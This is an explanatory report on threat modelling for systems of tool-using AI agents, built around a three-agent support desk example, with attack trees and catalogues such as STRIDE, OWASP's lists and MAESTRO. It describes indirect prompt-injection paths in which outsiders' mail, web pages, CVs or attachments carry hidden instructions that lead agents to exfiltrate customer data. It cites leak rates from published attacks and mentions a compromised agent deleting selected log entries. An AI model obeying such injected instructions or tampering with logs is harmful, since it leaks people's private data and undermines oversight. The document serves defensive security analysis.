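# How threat modelling lists misuse paths in systems of AI agents that use tools

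## What a misuse path is, and the example system used throughout

Threat modelling means working out how a system could be misused or broken, preferably while its builders can still change the design. Security engineers developed it for ordinary software, and analysts now also apply it to systems of AI agents. An agent here is a language model that chooses and carries out actions in a loop, with its own instructions and tools. When agents pass work to one another, harm can come from a series of steps that each look unremarkable. A misuse path is one such series, written out from its first step to the harm.

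The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners and researchers, reduces the practice to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Shostack, who worked on the questions between 2006 and 2014, explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) that he asked what can go wrong, rather than what the threats are, partly because people otherwise argue over what counts as a threat. The broad wording suits AI agents, which can do damage with no attacker present. A list of misuse paths answers the second question in detail. The team decides separately what to do about each path, and Shostack allows for accepting or transferring a risk as well as reducing or eliminating it.

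### The support desk and its inventory

Before listing any paths, the analyst writes down which harms count, who might cause them, and what the system consists of. The example throughout this report is a small support desk that a company runs with three agents named Reader, Records and Sender. Reader reads customers' mail and looks up web pages, such as a courier's delivery notices. Records finds the customer's details. Sender writes the reply or posts an update on the company's public help page. Company staff can also give the agents tasks directly.

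| Agent | Tools | What the tools do | Passes work to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | read_inbox, fetch_page | Bring in text written by outsiders (entry tools) | Records |
| Records | query_customers, read_files | Return private data (private-data tools) | Sender |
| Sender | send_mail, post_web | Send information outside the company (exit tools) | No other agent |

A tool is a function that an agent can call. A permission sets what an agent or tool may read, change or send. For instance, Records may read the customer database but may not write to it. A channel is any way information passes from one agent to another. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) models the link between agents as a message with a sender, a receiver and a text, and both channels in the support desk carry messages of this kind. Shared memory and shared files are channels too. *SoK* (Yang,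 Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, treats stored information separately from messages because it can keep influencing agents after the original exchange has ended.

A trust boundary is a line in the system diagram where information passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. One clearly runs between the public inbox and Reader. A designer might see no need for one between Reader and Records, since the company operates both.

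Formal descriptions of such systems use much the same inventory. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define a system as a set of agents, a hierarchy that fixes which agent may call which, and the set of tools available to each. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, give each agent a role, a set of permitted tools and a list of the other agents that may send it messages. Their attacker controls some of the content the agents process but not the agents themselves. The support desk faces the same kind of attacker, who could be anyone able to write to the inbox or publish a page that Reader will open. The harm is that private data reaches an outsider.

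### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An outsider who can only write text can still make the agents act through prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and follow it as an instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as an instruction in content from an outside source that has no authority to direct the system. The attack involves three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and the outside source that the agent consults during the task. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction in. From here on, "prompt injection" alone means the indirect form.

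David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no internal separation between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's data. Databases once had a similar weakness, but programmers can now send a query and its data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have as complete a fix, and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies.

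The phrase "confused deputy" goes back to Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked only that the compiler could write there, and the billing information was lost. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when they gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and that permission, and no way to keep them apart.

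A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf. Records and Sender can both become confused deputies. Records has permission to query the customer database, which the outsider lacks. If an instruction from the outsider's mail reaches Records, the query that follows is within Records' permissions, so checking those permissions won't reveal the problem. To see it, the analyst has to follow the whole sequence, including where the instruction came from and where the data goes next.

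### The definition

A misuse path is a sequence of steps from something an attacker or an error can start to a named harm, including the agents and tools used. In symbols it is

(s, (a₁, t₁), (a₂, t₂), …, (aₙ, tₙ), h)

where s is the start, h is the harm, and at step i the agent aᵢ uses the tool tᵢ. Four conditions apply:

- Someone or something in the model can bring about s: an outsider, a user or a plausible mistake.
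- Each agent has permission to use the tool at its step.
- Each step supplies what the next one needs, over one or more channels if the next step belongs to a different agent.
- The last step brings about h, and no step can drop out with h still following from the rest.

Two paths are the same if they have the same start, the same agents and tools in the same order, and the same harm.

Each step in a misuse path must produce what the next step needs, a condition that is easy to underrate. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) works through the example of a trading system in which a research agent reads the web and writes reports, and a separate agent reads those reports and can place trades. A tester can attack the two agents separately, using web text to make the research agent add particular wording to its report, and a doctored report to make the trading agent place a buy order. The two results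 form a single path if the web text can make the research agent write the exact wording that works on the trading agent.

Published definitions tend to be narrower about where a path starts. *AgentXploit* (2026) defines an attack path as "a feasible chain from an attacker-controlled value to a sensitive operation". *LLM agents security duality* (2026) starts attack path modelling at a first compromise. In both, the path starts with an attacker, whereas a misuse path can also start with an error. *AgentXploit* also cautions that reading a system's code can reveal candidate paths but does not prove that anyone can exploit them, which applies to misuse paths too.

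### The eight paths

An outsider's instruction can enter the support desk through either of Reader's two tools, Records can fetch private data with either of its two tools, and Sender can let the data out through either of its two tools, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 misuse paths.

| Path | Reader takes in the instruction with | Records gets the data with | Sender lets it out with |
|---|---|---|---|
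| 1 | read_inbox | query_customers | send_mail |
| 2 | read_inbox | query_customers | post_web |
| 3 | read_inbox | read_files | send_mail |
| 4 | read_inbox | read_files | post_web |
| 5 | fetch_page | query_customers | send_mail |
| 6 | fetch_page | query_customers | post_web |
| 7 | fetch_page | read_files | send_mail |
| 8 | fetch_page | read_files | post_web |

In Path 1, an outsider writes to the desk with an ordinary complaint and adds that, for audit purposes, the reply must include all customers' addresses and go to a certain mailbox. Reader passes the request on as part of the ticket, Records runs the query, and Sender mails the result. A version of a path with an unnecessary tool step is not listed separately. For example, if Records both queries the database and reads the files, either step could be removed and private data would still leave. Larger systems have far more paths,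 because the choices at each agent multiply.

All eight paths rest on the assumption that each agent will carry out its part of an injected instruction and pass on the rest. Real models do this some of the time. The closest published counterpart to the support desk is the system that Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) attacked in *OMNI-LEAK*. It has three agents: one that queries a staff database, one that sends email, and an orchestrator that assigns work to both. They hid an instruction in a public field of the database. When a user with access to private records asked a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in, the database agent could read the instruction, fetch every employee's social security number and tell the orchestrator to have them emailed out. Four of the five models they tested, all from 2025, leaked data at least once. With gpt-4.1-mini, the system leaked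 on average once every 4 to 9 queries. With claude-sonnet-4, it never leaked in 3,000 runs. But when they kept claude-sonnet-4 as the orchestrator and used gpt-4.1-mini for the agents beneath it, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the instruction, so the orchestrator could no longer see any sign of the injection. The presence of one resistant agent is therefore a weak reason to remove a path from the list.

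An agent can relay an instruction without acting on it. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a similar trio of agents on GPT-5.2 and protected each with CaMeL, a defence that keeps outside text away from the part of the agent that plans its tool calls. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans, but the orchestrator's plan was to put a summary of the database contents into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an email addressed to the attacker. On the team's five-model benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with a version that also keeps outside data apart from instructions when agents talk to each other. Paul and Nandy report a higher rate, 31%, for injection from one agent to another, but they tested older models and took the worst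 result of three models for each attack.

Relaying is therefore a worst-case assumption. It is sensible while making the list, because nobody tests or blocks a path that the list leaves out. Later testing can measure how often each path works.

### Vulnerabilities, threat categories and routes

A vulnerability is a weakness in one place, such as Reader's inability to tell a customer's data from an instruction, which lies on all eight paths. A threat category is a heading, such as "prompt injection" or "data leakage", that covers many possible events in many systems. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, argues that listing "prompt injection" as a single line item is only the start of a threat model, since an injection can spread through an agent's planning, tools, memory and messages to other agents.

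A route is the sequence of agents alone. The support desk has one route, from Reader to Records to Sender, and eight paths along it. If the company removed post_web from Sender, four of those paths would disappear, but the route would not change.

### Who starts the path

Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions for an attacker: outside the system, at its ordinary user interface, in control of one of the agents, or in control of shared parts such as the coordinator or the message router. For the support desk, the main distinction is between outsiders and users. All eight paths involve compromise by an outsider, but a user can also misuse the system deliberately. For example, a member of staff might tell Records to find a former partner's file and have Sender mail it to a private address. The staff member is entitled to give the agents orders, so this is not a confused-deputy attack,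 and a filter that looks for injected text would find none. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) leaves human misuse, such as malware writing, to a separate literature, but an analyst trying to prevent a specific harm has to cover both outsider compromise and user misuse.

The experiment by Naik and colleagues shows how much the starting point of a misuse path matters. An employee without access to private records cannot get them by asking, because the database agent cannot reach those records on that employee's behalf. But the same employee can plant an instruction in the public data and wait for a colleague with more access to ask a question. These are two paths to the same harm by the same person, and access control stops only the direct request.

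Some harm happens without an attacker. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways into systems of AI agents, includes insiders among its five classes of adversary and notes that their errors, as well as their misuse, can get past defences built against outsiders.

### Hard cases

Suppose two outsiders write to the inbox. One presents the demand for customer data as an audit rule, the other as a step that must come before any reply. If the agents use the same tools in response, both emails belong to Path 1. A list with a separate path for each wording would never end because, as David C notes, there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. Wording does affect how often a path works. Against gemini-2.5-flash, Naik and colleagues needed between 4 and 14 queries per leak when they presented the text as a compliance rule, and between 19 and 50 when it prescribed a fixed output format. Those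 figures belong in the test results for the path.

A path can also loop. Sender could mail the desk's own inbox, where Reader would pick the message up and begin again. The inventory above does not contain this channel, and real systems have such channels too. If the harm would follow without the extra loop, the loop fails the last condition of the definition and the path is simply Path 1. Without that condition, one loop would produce an endless list of paths. A loop does count if the harm depends on it. Suppose Records looked up private data only for requests from the desk's own address. An outsider's mail would fail that test on the first pass, but Records could still hand the text on without looking anything up, and Sender could mail it to the desk's inbox. On the second pass the text would come from the desk's own address, so Records would run the query and Sender would mail out the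 result. Private data would leave only after both passes, so the longer sequence would be a path in its own right.

Suppose an employee uploads new customer email addresses with the column shifted by one row, so every customer is listed with another customer's address. A customer asks an ordinary question about a bill. Records looks up the account, Sender emails the details to the address on file, and a stranger receives them. This is a misuse path, although the word "misuse" fits badly. It starts with an error, every step is within the agents' permissions, and private data reaches an outsider. Chu makes the related point that authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when no single one does. This path is not among the eight because those start with instructions injected through an outsider's text, and the same harm can start in other ways.

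The answer changes if the harm is the wrong address itself. The company has not named that harm, and no agent could cause it, because none of the three can write to the database. If the company later gave Records a tool for updating customer details, the analyst would need to name the new harm and make a separate list for it.

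## Threat catalogues applied to a diagram of the system

The eight paths through the support desk all lead to one harm, which the analyst named before starting. A threat catalogue, which is a fixed list of kinds of threat, can help the analyst find harms that nobody has named yet. For each part of the system, the analyst asks which threats on the list could occur there. Teams often work from a data flow diagram.

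### The data flow diagram

A data flow diagram shows where information enters a system, where it goes and where it stays. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic form with four types of element. Processes act on data, stores hold it, outside parties send or receive it, and flows connect the other three. Analysts then draw trust boundaries across the flows.

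An agent is a process, and so the support desk's diagram has 18 elements, if a request and its answer count as one flow:

- Two outside parties: the public (customers, couriers and any attacker) and the company's staff.
- Three processes: Reader, Records and Sender.
- Two stores: the customer database and the company's files.
- Eleven flows: mail and web pages from the public to Reader, tasks from staff to each of the three agents, data from each store to Records, tickets from Reader to Records, results from Records to Sender, and mail and help-page posts from Sender to the public.

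The four flows between the public and the agents cross one trust boundary. Another belongs on the flow from Reader to Records, even though the company runs both agents, because a ticket can contain text that an outsider wrote. The flow from Records to Sender needs one for the same reason. An analyst is more likely to notice the need for these two boundaries after labelling each flow with both the agent that sends it and the people who could have written its contents.

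Once the diagram is finished, the analyst checks each element in turn against the catalogue. For the tickets that go from Reader to Records, the analyst asks questions such as whether anyone could change a ticket on the way, whether a ticket could show private data to the wrong person, and whether anyone could stop tickets from arriving. The analyst writes down each threat that seems possible and briefly explains why any other entry does not apply.

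### STRIDE's six categories

The best-known catalogue is STRIDE, which came out of Microsoft and takes its name from the initials of its six categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An outsider writes to the inbox as a customer and asks for that customer's account details |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters a courier's delivery notice before Reader fetches it |
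| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can prove it | A staff member denies having ordered a message, and the logs show only that Sender sent it |
| Information disclosure | Showing data to someone who should not see it | Sender mails customers' addresses to a stranger |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | An outsider floods the inbox with very long mails and Reader falls behind |
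| Elevation of privilege | Doing something without having permission for it | An instruction in an outsider's mail makes Records run a query that the outsider could not run |

Some categories make little sense for some elements. Under the usual mapping, analysts ask about spoofing and repudiation for outside parties, about all six categories for processes, and about tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for stores and flows. For the support desk, this gives (2 × 2) + (3 × 6) + (2 × 3) + (11 × 3) = 61 questions, compared with 18 × 6 = 108 if analysts asked about every category at every element.

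A catalogue entry covers one kind of threat at one element, which is only part of a misuse path. The table above contains two parts of Path 1: the query that Records should not have run and the mail that Sender should not have sent. The analyst still has to notice that one leads to the other.

### Lists written for agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, maintains a list of threats to agents in *Agentic AI* (2025). OWASP argues that older methods such as STRIDE are based on traditional software weaknesses, and that analysts must expand them or map them to AI weaknesses. The first version of the list, from February 2025, numbered its threats T1 to T15. *Agent Security*, a review of the list, puts three of them under multi-agent systems: false information passed between agents, rogue agents, and attacks by people on a system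 of agents.

OWASP updated the list to version 1.1 in December 2025 and released a shorter one alongside it. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give its ten entries:

1. Agent goal hijack
2. Tool misuse
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
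8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

Several of these apply directly to the support desk. For example, an outsider's mail could hijack Reader's goal. Unexpected code execution does not apply because none of the three agents can run code. Tool misuse covers errors as well as attacks, since TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts among its causes. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident for six of the ten entries, but not for insecure communication between agents or cascading failures, the two that most clearly depend on having several agents.

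MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) divides the system differently, into seven layers that run from the language model at the bottom to the agents' dealings with the outside world at the top. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The framework lists threats for each layer. The analyst splits the system into these layers, looks for threats within each one, and then looks for threats that cross from one layer to another. The remaining steps are to rate the risks, plan the fixes and monitor the system.

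In Huang's example of a threat that crosses layers, an attacker breaks into the server software that runs an agent and puts false data into the agent's store. The model then learns from that data at its next update. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same layers to messages between agents. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that describes its abilities and gives its address. An attacker can put a forged card at a lookalike web address, and other agents may then send their tasks, including any private data in them, to the attacker. Habler and colleagues place this threat in two layers, the agent software and the infrastructure beneath it.

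*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller change to STRIDE by adding a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. These include prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false information in what an agent remembers or is working from), unsafe use of tools and interference with an agent's reasoning. Bandara, Hass and colleagues also built software that reads a system diagram and proposes threats in all seven categories.

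### An expense agent, layer by layer

OWASP applied MAESTRO to three systems in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0*, dated 23 April 2025. The guide predates both the Top 10 and version 1.1 of the main threat list. OWASP's page still lists v1.0, along with the second edition of a related guide, *Securing Agentic Applications*, dated 10 November 2026.

One of its cases is an agent that handles employees' expense claims. The agent reads a claim, searches the company's expense policy for passages with a similar meaning, and decides whether to approve it. A person reviews the decisions. *Case Studies*, part of a playbook that condenses the guide, lists seven main threats within the system. The table sorts these threats by Huang's definitions of the layers and shows the matching part of the support desk.

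| Layer | In the support desk | Threat to the expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model behind each agent | The agent approves a receipt once and flags the same receipt the next time (T16) |
| 2. Data operations | The customer database and files | The search index still holds an old policy (T17), or a cleverly worded claim brings up a lenient rule (T18) |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The code that passes tickets between agents | The agent goes from gathering data to approval and skips validation (T19) |
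| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The company's servers | Someone leaves the agent's login details in a code repository (T22) |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The logs of what agents did | A compromised agent deletes selected log entries and keeps the rest (T23) |
| 6. Security and compliance | The rule that Records may read but not write | The policy engine applies a default approval limit instead of the department's own (T24) |
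| 7. Agent ecosystem | The agents' dealings with staff, the public and one another | None among the main threats |

The playbook rates a combination of failures in the first three layers as the most dangerous. In it, the model invents a rule, the search returns a passage that appears to support it, and the agent approves a claim it should have refused. This is close to a misuse path as defined earlier, with an error at the start and a wrongful payment as the harm. An analyst who looked only at the model would probably record "invented facts" and miss the rest of the path.

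The expense system has only one agent, so none of its threats needs a second. The guide's case on ElizaOS, software for agents that trade on blockchains, includes a threat that requires several agents (T38). The agents react to the same market signals, each reaction sets off further ones, and the price of a token crashes. This can happen without an attacker, and an analyst who tested a single agent might see nothing wrong. The other main threats in that case, such as a malicious plugin that steals an agent's credentials or an agent that keeps resubmitting a costly transaction, can happen with one agent.

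*Navigating the Labyrinth*, a summary of the guide, gives more examples involving several agents. In one, sensitive data spreads through compromised exchanges between agents. In another, someone bypasses a permission check by going through a chain of agents that follow different access rules. The support desk is vulnerable to a version of this because Reader cannot query the customer database but can pass a request to Records, which can.

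### How the number of entries grows

The work of going through a catalogue grows only linearly with the size of the system. Checking E elements against C categories takes at most E × C questions, so doubling either number doubles the maximum. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats, and checking each of them against the support desk's 18 elements would take 3,474 questions.

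Flows between agents can grow faster than the number of agents. Among n agents, each of which can send messages to every other, there are n(n − 1) flows, counting each direction separately. If each agent also brings k elements of its own, including itself and its stores, the number of entries is at most

C × (kn + n(n − 1)).

The number of flows grows in line with the number of agents if they form a single line, and roughly with its square if they can all message one another. Ten agents in a single line have 9 flows between them, which makes 54 questions when each of STRIDE's six categories is applied to each flow. Ten agents that can all message one another have 90 flows, or 540 questions. Most designs fall between the two.

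These totals are manageable, at least for a system of ordinary size. The small company's system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied has 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 outside parties. That is 46 elements and at most 276 questions under STRIDE, or 166 with the usual mapping. As components are added, the number of catalogue entries grows no faster than the formula allows. *Overview*, the introduction to the MAESTRO playbook, says that the attack surface "grows combinatorially, not linearly", which is a fair description of the number of ways to combine steps into paths.

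MAESTRO's search across layers also has a fixed size, because there are always seven layers, however large the system gets. They form 21 pairs and 120 combinations of two or more. But each layer contains more components as the system grows. "Layers 2 and 3" could refer to one store and one agent or to hundreds of each, and the analyst still has to work out which of them an attack could connect.

### Whether STRIDE fits agents

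Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point but thinks it needs substantial additions before it suits agents. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, go further and call it inadequate, partly because it treats the system's structure as static. The case against STRIDE can be set out in four steps:

1. An attacker can cause harm by changing what an agent is trying to do, while the agent uses only its own permissions.
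2. None of STRIDE's six categories names a redirected goal.
3. Analysts apply the categories to one element at a time, and every step of a misuse path can look normal at its own element.
4. A STRIDE review can therefore cover every element and still miss such paths.

Prompt injection and the confused deputy are good reasons to accept the opening claim. The claim about categories is weaker than it looks, because what an attacker gains from redirecting a goal often fits a category even though the redirected goal itself has none. For example, when an outsider's mail leads Records to run a query, the outsider gains the use of a permission that belongs to Records, which is elevation of privilege.

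The usual mapping makes this easy to overlook because it applies elevation of privilege only to processes, and the query is within Records' own permissions. Applying the category to the flow from Reader to Records helps, because the analyst then asks whether a ticket could make Records do something that the ticket's author could not. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) similarly keeps STRIDE's six categories and interprets each for language models.

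Applying the categories to flows works less well when there is no attacker. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, describe goal drift, in which a task changes slightly each time one agent hands it to another. Suppose a customer asks for a copy of her bill, Reader's ticket asks for the bills at her address, and Sender mails her a housemate's bill as well. STRIDE covers the result as information disclosure at Sender, but has no category that would lead an analyst to look for the cause. Adding a category for redirected or drifting goals would help.

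The strongest objection is that analysts work through one element at a time, but this applies to any list read one entry at a time. An analyst can tick off "goal hijack" at Reader and "tool misuse" at Sender without connecting them. *Every Component Passed Review*, a talk at the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, recommends dividing the system into zones for this reason. OWASP's Top 10 lists what can go wrong, and the zones help the analyst see where to look and how an attack moves between parts of the system.

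MAESTRO makes the search for connections a separate step, but Huang only tells analysts to analyse how the layers interact and consider how a weakness in one could affect the others. Huang gives no procedure for listing every connection, so two careful analysts could find different threats. Some harmful sequences also consist entirely of tool calls that the agents have permission to make, and a catalogue entry for a single tool won't reveal those sequences.

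### Evidence that the newer lists find more

The newer lists name more threats. The multi-agent guide's numbering runs to T47, up from T15 in the original list, and *Case Studies* argues that an analyst who stopped at T15 would miss some of the most important findings. But the playbook describes its cases as plausible scenarios, not records of real incidents. To show that the longer list helps, someone would have to give it to analysts and check what they found against what can really go wrong.

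Zambare and colleagues used MAESTRO to analyse a single working agent that monitors a computer network, then carried out two of the attacks they had identified. They replayed network traffic until the agent slowed down, and they altered the log file that it used as its memory. Both attacks worked, which shows that MAESTRO can lead an analyst to real threats. But the experiment offers little support for the claim that STRIDE would have missed them, because STRIDE already has categories for both, denial of service and tampering.

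Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security frameworks against their list of 193 threats and gave the highest score, 65.3%, to OWASP's work on agents. They also report that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any single category, so the 65.3% is probably a share of the maximum possible score and can't be the share of threats covered. The list also needs some caution, because an AI model produced about 1,700 candidate threats from descriptions of multi-agent systems and a specialist in such systems then reviewed them. The scores measure how well each framework's contents match that list, and an analyst using the framework may find a different set of threats.

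Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt propose 17 further classes of threat. By their count, OWASP's guide omits ten of them and covers the other seven only in part. One of the ten is an attack that splits a harmful task among several agents, each of which follows its own rules. Another is an agent that inherits permission to carry out the tasks it was supposed to check.

Bandara and colleagues give little evidence for their conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification". They trained their models on about 1,200 software-generated diagrams and threat labels. They report how the models' errors fell during training, and they acknowledge signs of overfitting, meaning that the models did better on the training examples than on new ones. In one of the few before-and-after results they show, a model found only prompt injection in a diagram before training, and afterwards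 also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use. Those are the kinds of threat that the new category contains, so the model may mainly have learned which labels to expect. The paper gives no precision or recall, the usual measures of what share of reported threats are real and what share of real threats the software finds.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues came closer to testing the newer methods in ordinary use. They searched the research literature, narrowed 337 papers to eight, and chose three methods for systems with generative AI. They applied all three to the small company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports, and compared the results with OWASP's earlier Top 10 for language model applications. Each method found some of the relevant threats, but the three differed considerably, and they gave limited help with software suppliers and security problems that involve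 people. The researchers did not include MAESTRO or OWASP's lists for agents, and they did not run plain STRIDE on the same system for comparison.

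## Attack trees, which work back from a harm

After going through a catalogue, an analyst has a list of threats to separate parts of the system but still has to work out which of them combine to cause a particular harm. An attack tree is a diagram for doing this. The analyst puts one harm at the top and breaks it down into the steps that would cause it. Schneier (1999) named the method in *Attack Trees*, although engineers had long used similar diagrams, called fault trees, to study how machines fail.

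### Roots, leaves, AND and OR

The harm, or the attacker's goal, is the root of the tree. The ways of reaching that goal are below it, and the analyst can break each of them down further. A step that the analyst does not break down is a leaf.

Branches join either at an OR, where any one of them is enough, or at an AND, where the attacker needs all of them. In Schneier's example, a burglar can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging a faulty installation and coming back later, so these four branches join at an OR. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it. That requires the burglar to listen in and the owner to say the combination aloud, so these two conditions join at an AND.

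The analyst can then give each leaf a value and work upwards. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR is possible when at least one branch is, and an AND only when all of them are. If the values are costs, an OR costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND costs the sum of its branches. A control at one leaf helps only until another branch becomes easier. In one version of the safe example, the cheapest attack is a $20,000 bribe. Schneier supposes that the company pays the employee more, which raises the cost of a bribe to $80,000. The cheapest attack then costs only $60,000, because the burglar can switch to threats.

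### The tree for the support desk

For the support desk, the root is private data reaching an outsider who can only write text, the same harm that the eight paths lead to. Three things have to happen for this harm to occur, and each can happen in two ways.

```
Private data reaches an outsider (AND)
├── Reader takes in the outsider's instruction (OR)
│   ├── read_inbox
│   └── fetch_page
├── Records gets private data (OR)
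│   ├── query_customers
│   └── read_files
└── Sender lets the data out (OR)
    ├── send_mail
    └── post_web
```

The tree has one AND, three ORs and six leaves. Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, gave such diagrams an exact meaning. For them, a tree stands for a collection of attacks, and each attack is a collection of leaves. If ⟦x⟧ means all the attacks that achieve x, the rules in simplified form are:

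- For a leaf a, ⟦a⟧ = {{a}}. The only attack is the step itself.
- For an OR, ⟦x OR y⟧ = ⟦x⟧ ∪ ⟦y⟧. Any attack on either branch will do.
- For an AND, ⟦x AND y⟧ = {A ∪ B : A ∈ ⟦x⟧, B ∈ ⟦y⟧}. Each attack on one branch joins with each attack on the other.

In the support desk, the OR at Reader gives {read_inbox} and {fetch_page}, and the OR at Records gives {query_customers} and {read_files}. Joining them gives four pairs:

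- {read_inbox, query_customers}
- {read_inbox, read_files}
- {fetch_page, query_customers}
- {fetch_page, read_files}

Adding either send_mail or post_web to each pair gives eight sets of three. The first pair in the list becomes Path 1 with send_mail and Path 2 with post_web, and the other pairs give Paths 3 to 8 in the same way.

All eight are minimal attack sets, meaning that the steps in each set together produce the harm and none can be dropped. Mauw and Oostdijk's rules do not guarantee this for every tree. If the analyst added a branch at Records for using both of its tools, the rules would also produce {read_inbox, query_customers, read_files, send_mail}, which is Path 1 plus an unnecessary step. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) defines a tree's meaning by its minimal attacks alone, which excludes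 any set that contains a smaller successful one. The definition of a misuse path likewise excludes unnecessary steps.

To stop every attack, the company has to remove both leaves under one of the ORs, which is easy to see from the tree. The tree also grows more slowly than the list of sets. With a third tool for each agent, the tree would have nine leaves and the list would have 27 sets.

A set of leaves omits two things that a misuse path includes, the order of the steps and the handovers between agents. The analyst can add the handovers as two leaves directly under the AND, one for Reader passing the instruction to Records and one for Records passing the data and the outsider's address to Sender. There are still eight sets, but each now has five leaves. Both new leaves appear in every set, so reliably stopping either handover would stop all eight attacks.

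Two analysts may draw different trees for the same system. For example, a staff member who wants to leak data can give the agents an order. One analyst might add "staff member gives the order" as a third leaf next to read_inbox and fetch_page. Another might draw a separate branch for staff and repeat the parts for Records and Sender under it. Both trees produce the same 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 sets. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that two rewriting rules can turn any tree into any other with the same attacks, so analysts can choose whichever layout is easier to check.

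Schneider, the practitioner who warned against listing prompt injection as a single item, recommends first tracing realistic attacks through the system, then drawing trees only for the riskiest ones to find where a control would stop them. This saves work, but an attack that nobody thought of during the tracing may never get a tree.

### MATRA: from harm to risk score

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, use attack trees to rate the risks of a particular AI agent in a particular company. The method, published in May 2026, adapts a risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has four stages:

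1. **System analysis.** The analyst draws a data flow diagram and lists the assets that need protection, such as databases and passwords.
2. **Impact assessment.** The analyst chooses the relevant threat sources, which can include accidents. The system's owner then rates the damage if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, as low, moderate or high. The analyst turns these ratings into specific harms, called impact scenarios.
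3. **Attack tree construction.** The analyst breaks each impact scenario down into the steps that could cause it.
4. **Risk quantification.** The analyst rates how likely each step is and combines the ratings into a score.

The trees have four levels.

| Level | Meaning | Example in the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | The harm at the root | An outsider receives customers' private data |
| Objective | Something that must succeed for the harm to occur | The data leaves the company |
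| Technique | A general method of achieving the objective | Sending data out with a tool |
| Vector | That method at a particular place in this system | Sender uses send_mail |

At the third level, the analyst searches threat catalogues such as OWASP's for techniques that could achieve an objective, then uses the data flow diagram to find where each technique could work.

To rate a vector, the analyst compares the attacker's skill with the skill that the vector requires, and then considers how likely the attempt is to get past existing controls. A lookup table combines the two into a likelihood of low, moderate or high. Two rules carry the ratings up the tree:

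- An objective is as likely as its most likely vector, because an attacker will choose the easiest way.
- The impact is as likely as its least likely objective, because every objective has to succeed.

The risk score is the likelihood multiplied by the impact, each rated low (1), moderate (2) or high (3), so it ranges from 1 to 9.

### A customer who wants other customers' data

Van hamme and colleagues apply the method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with one agent that can run commands on a computer, change files, browse the web, send messages and keep a long-term memory. In their scenario, a developer who runs a small booking website instructs the agent through the messaging app Telegram and lets it answer customers' emails. The agent can also query the website's live database.

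A malicious customer sends a support email with an attachment that contains hidden instructions for the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out. The customer must achieve two objectives, manipulating the agent and getting the data out. Both are rated high for likelihood because the attack needs little skill. The impact is also rated high because leaked customer data could bring regulatory trouble, so the risk score is 3 × 3 = 9.

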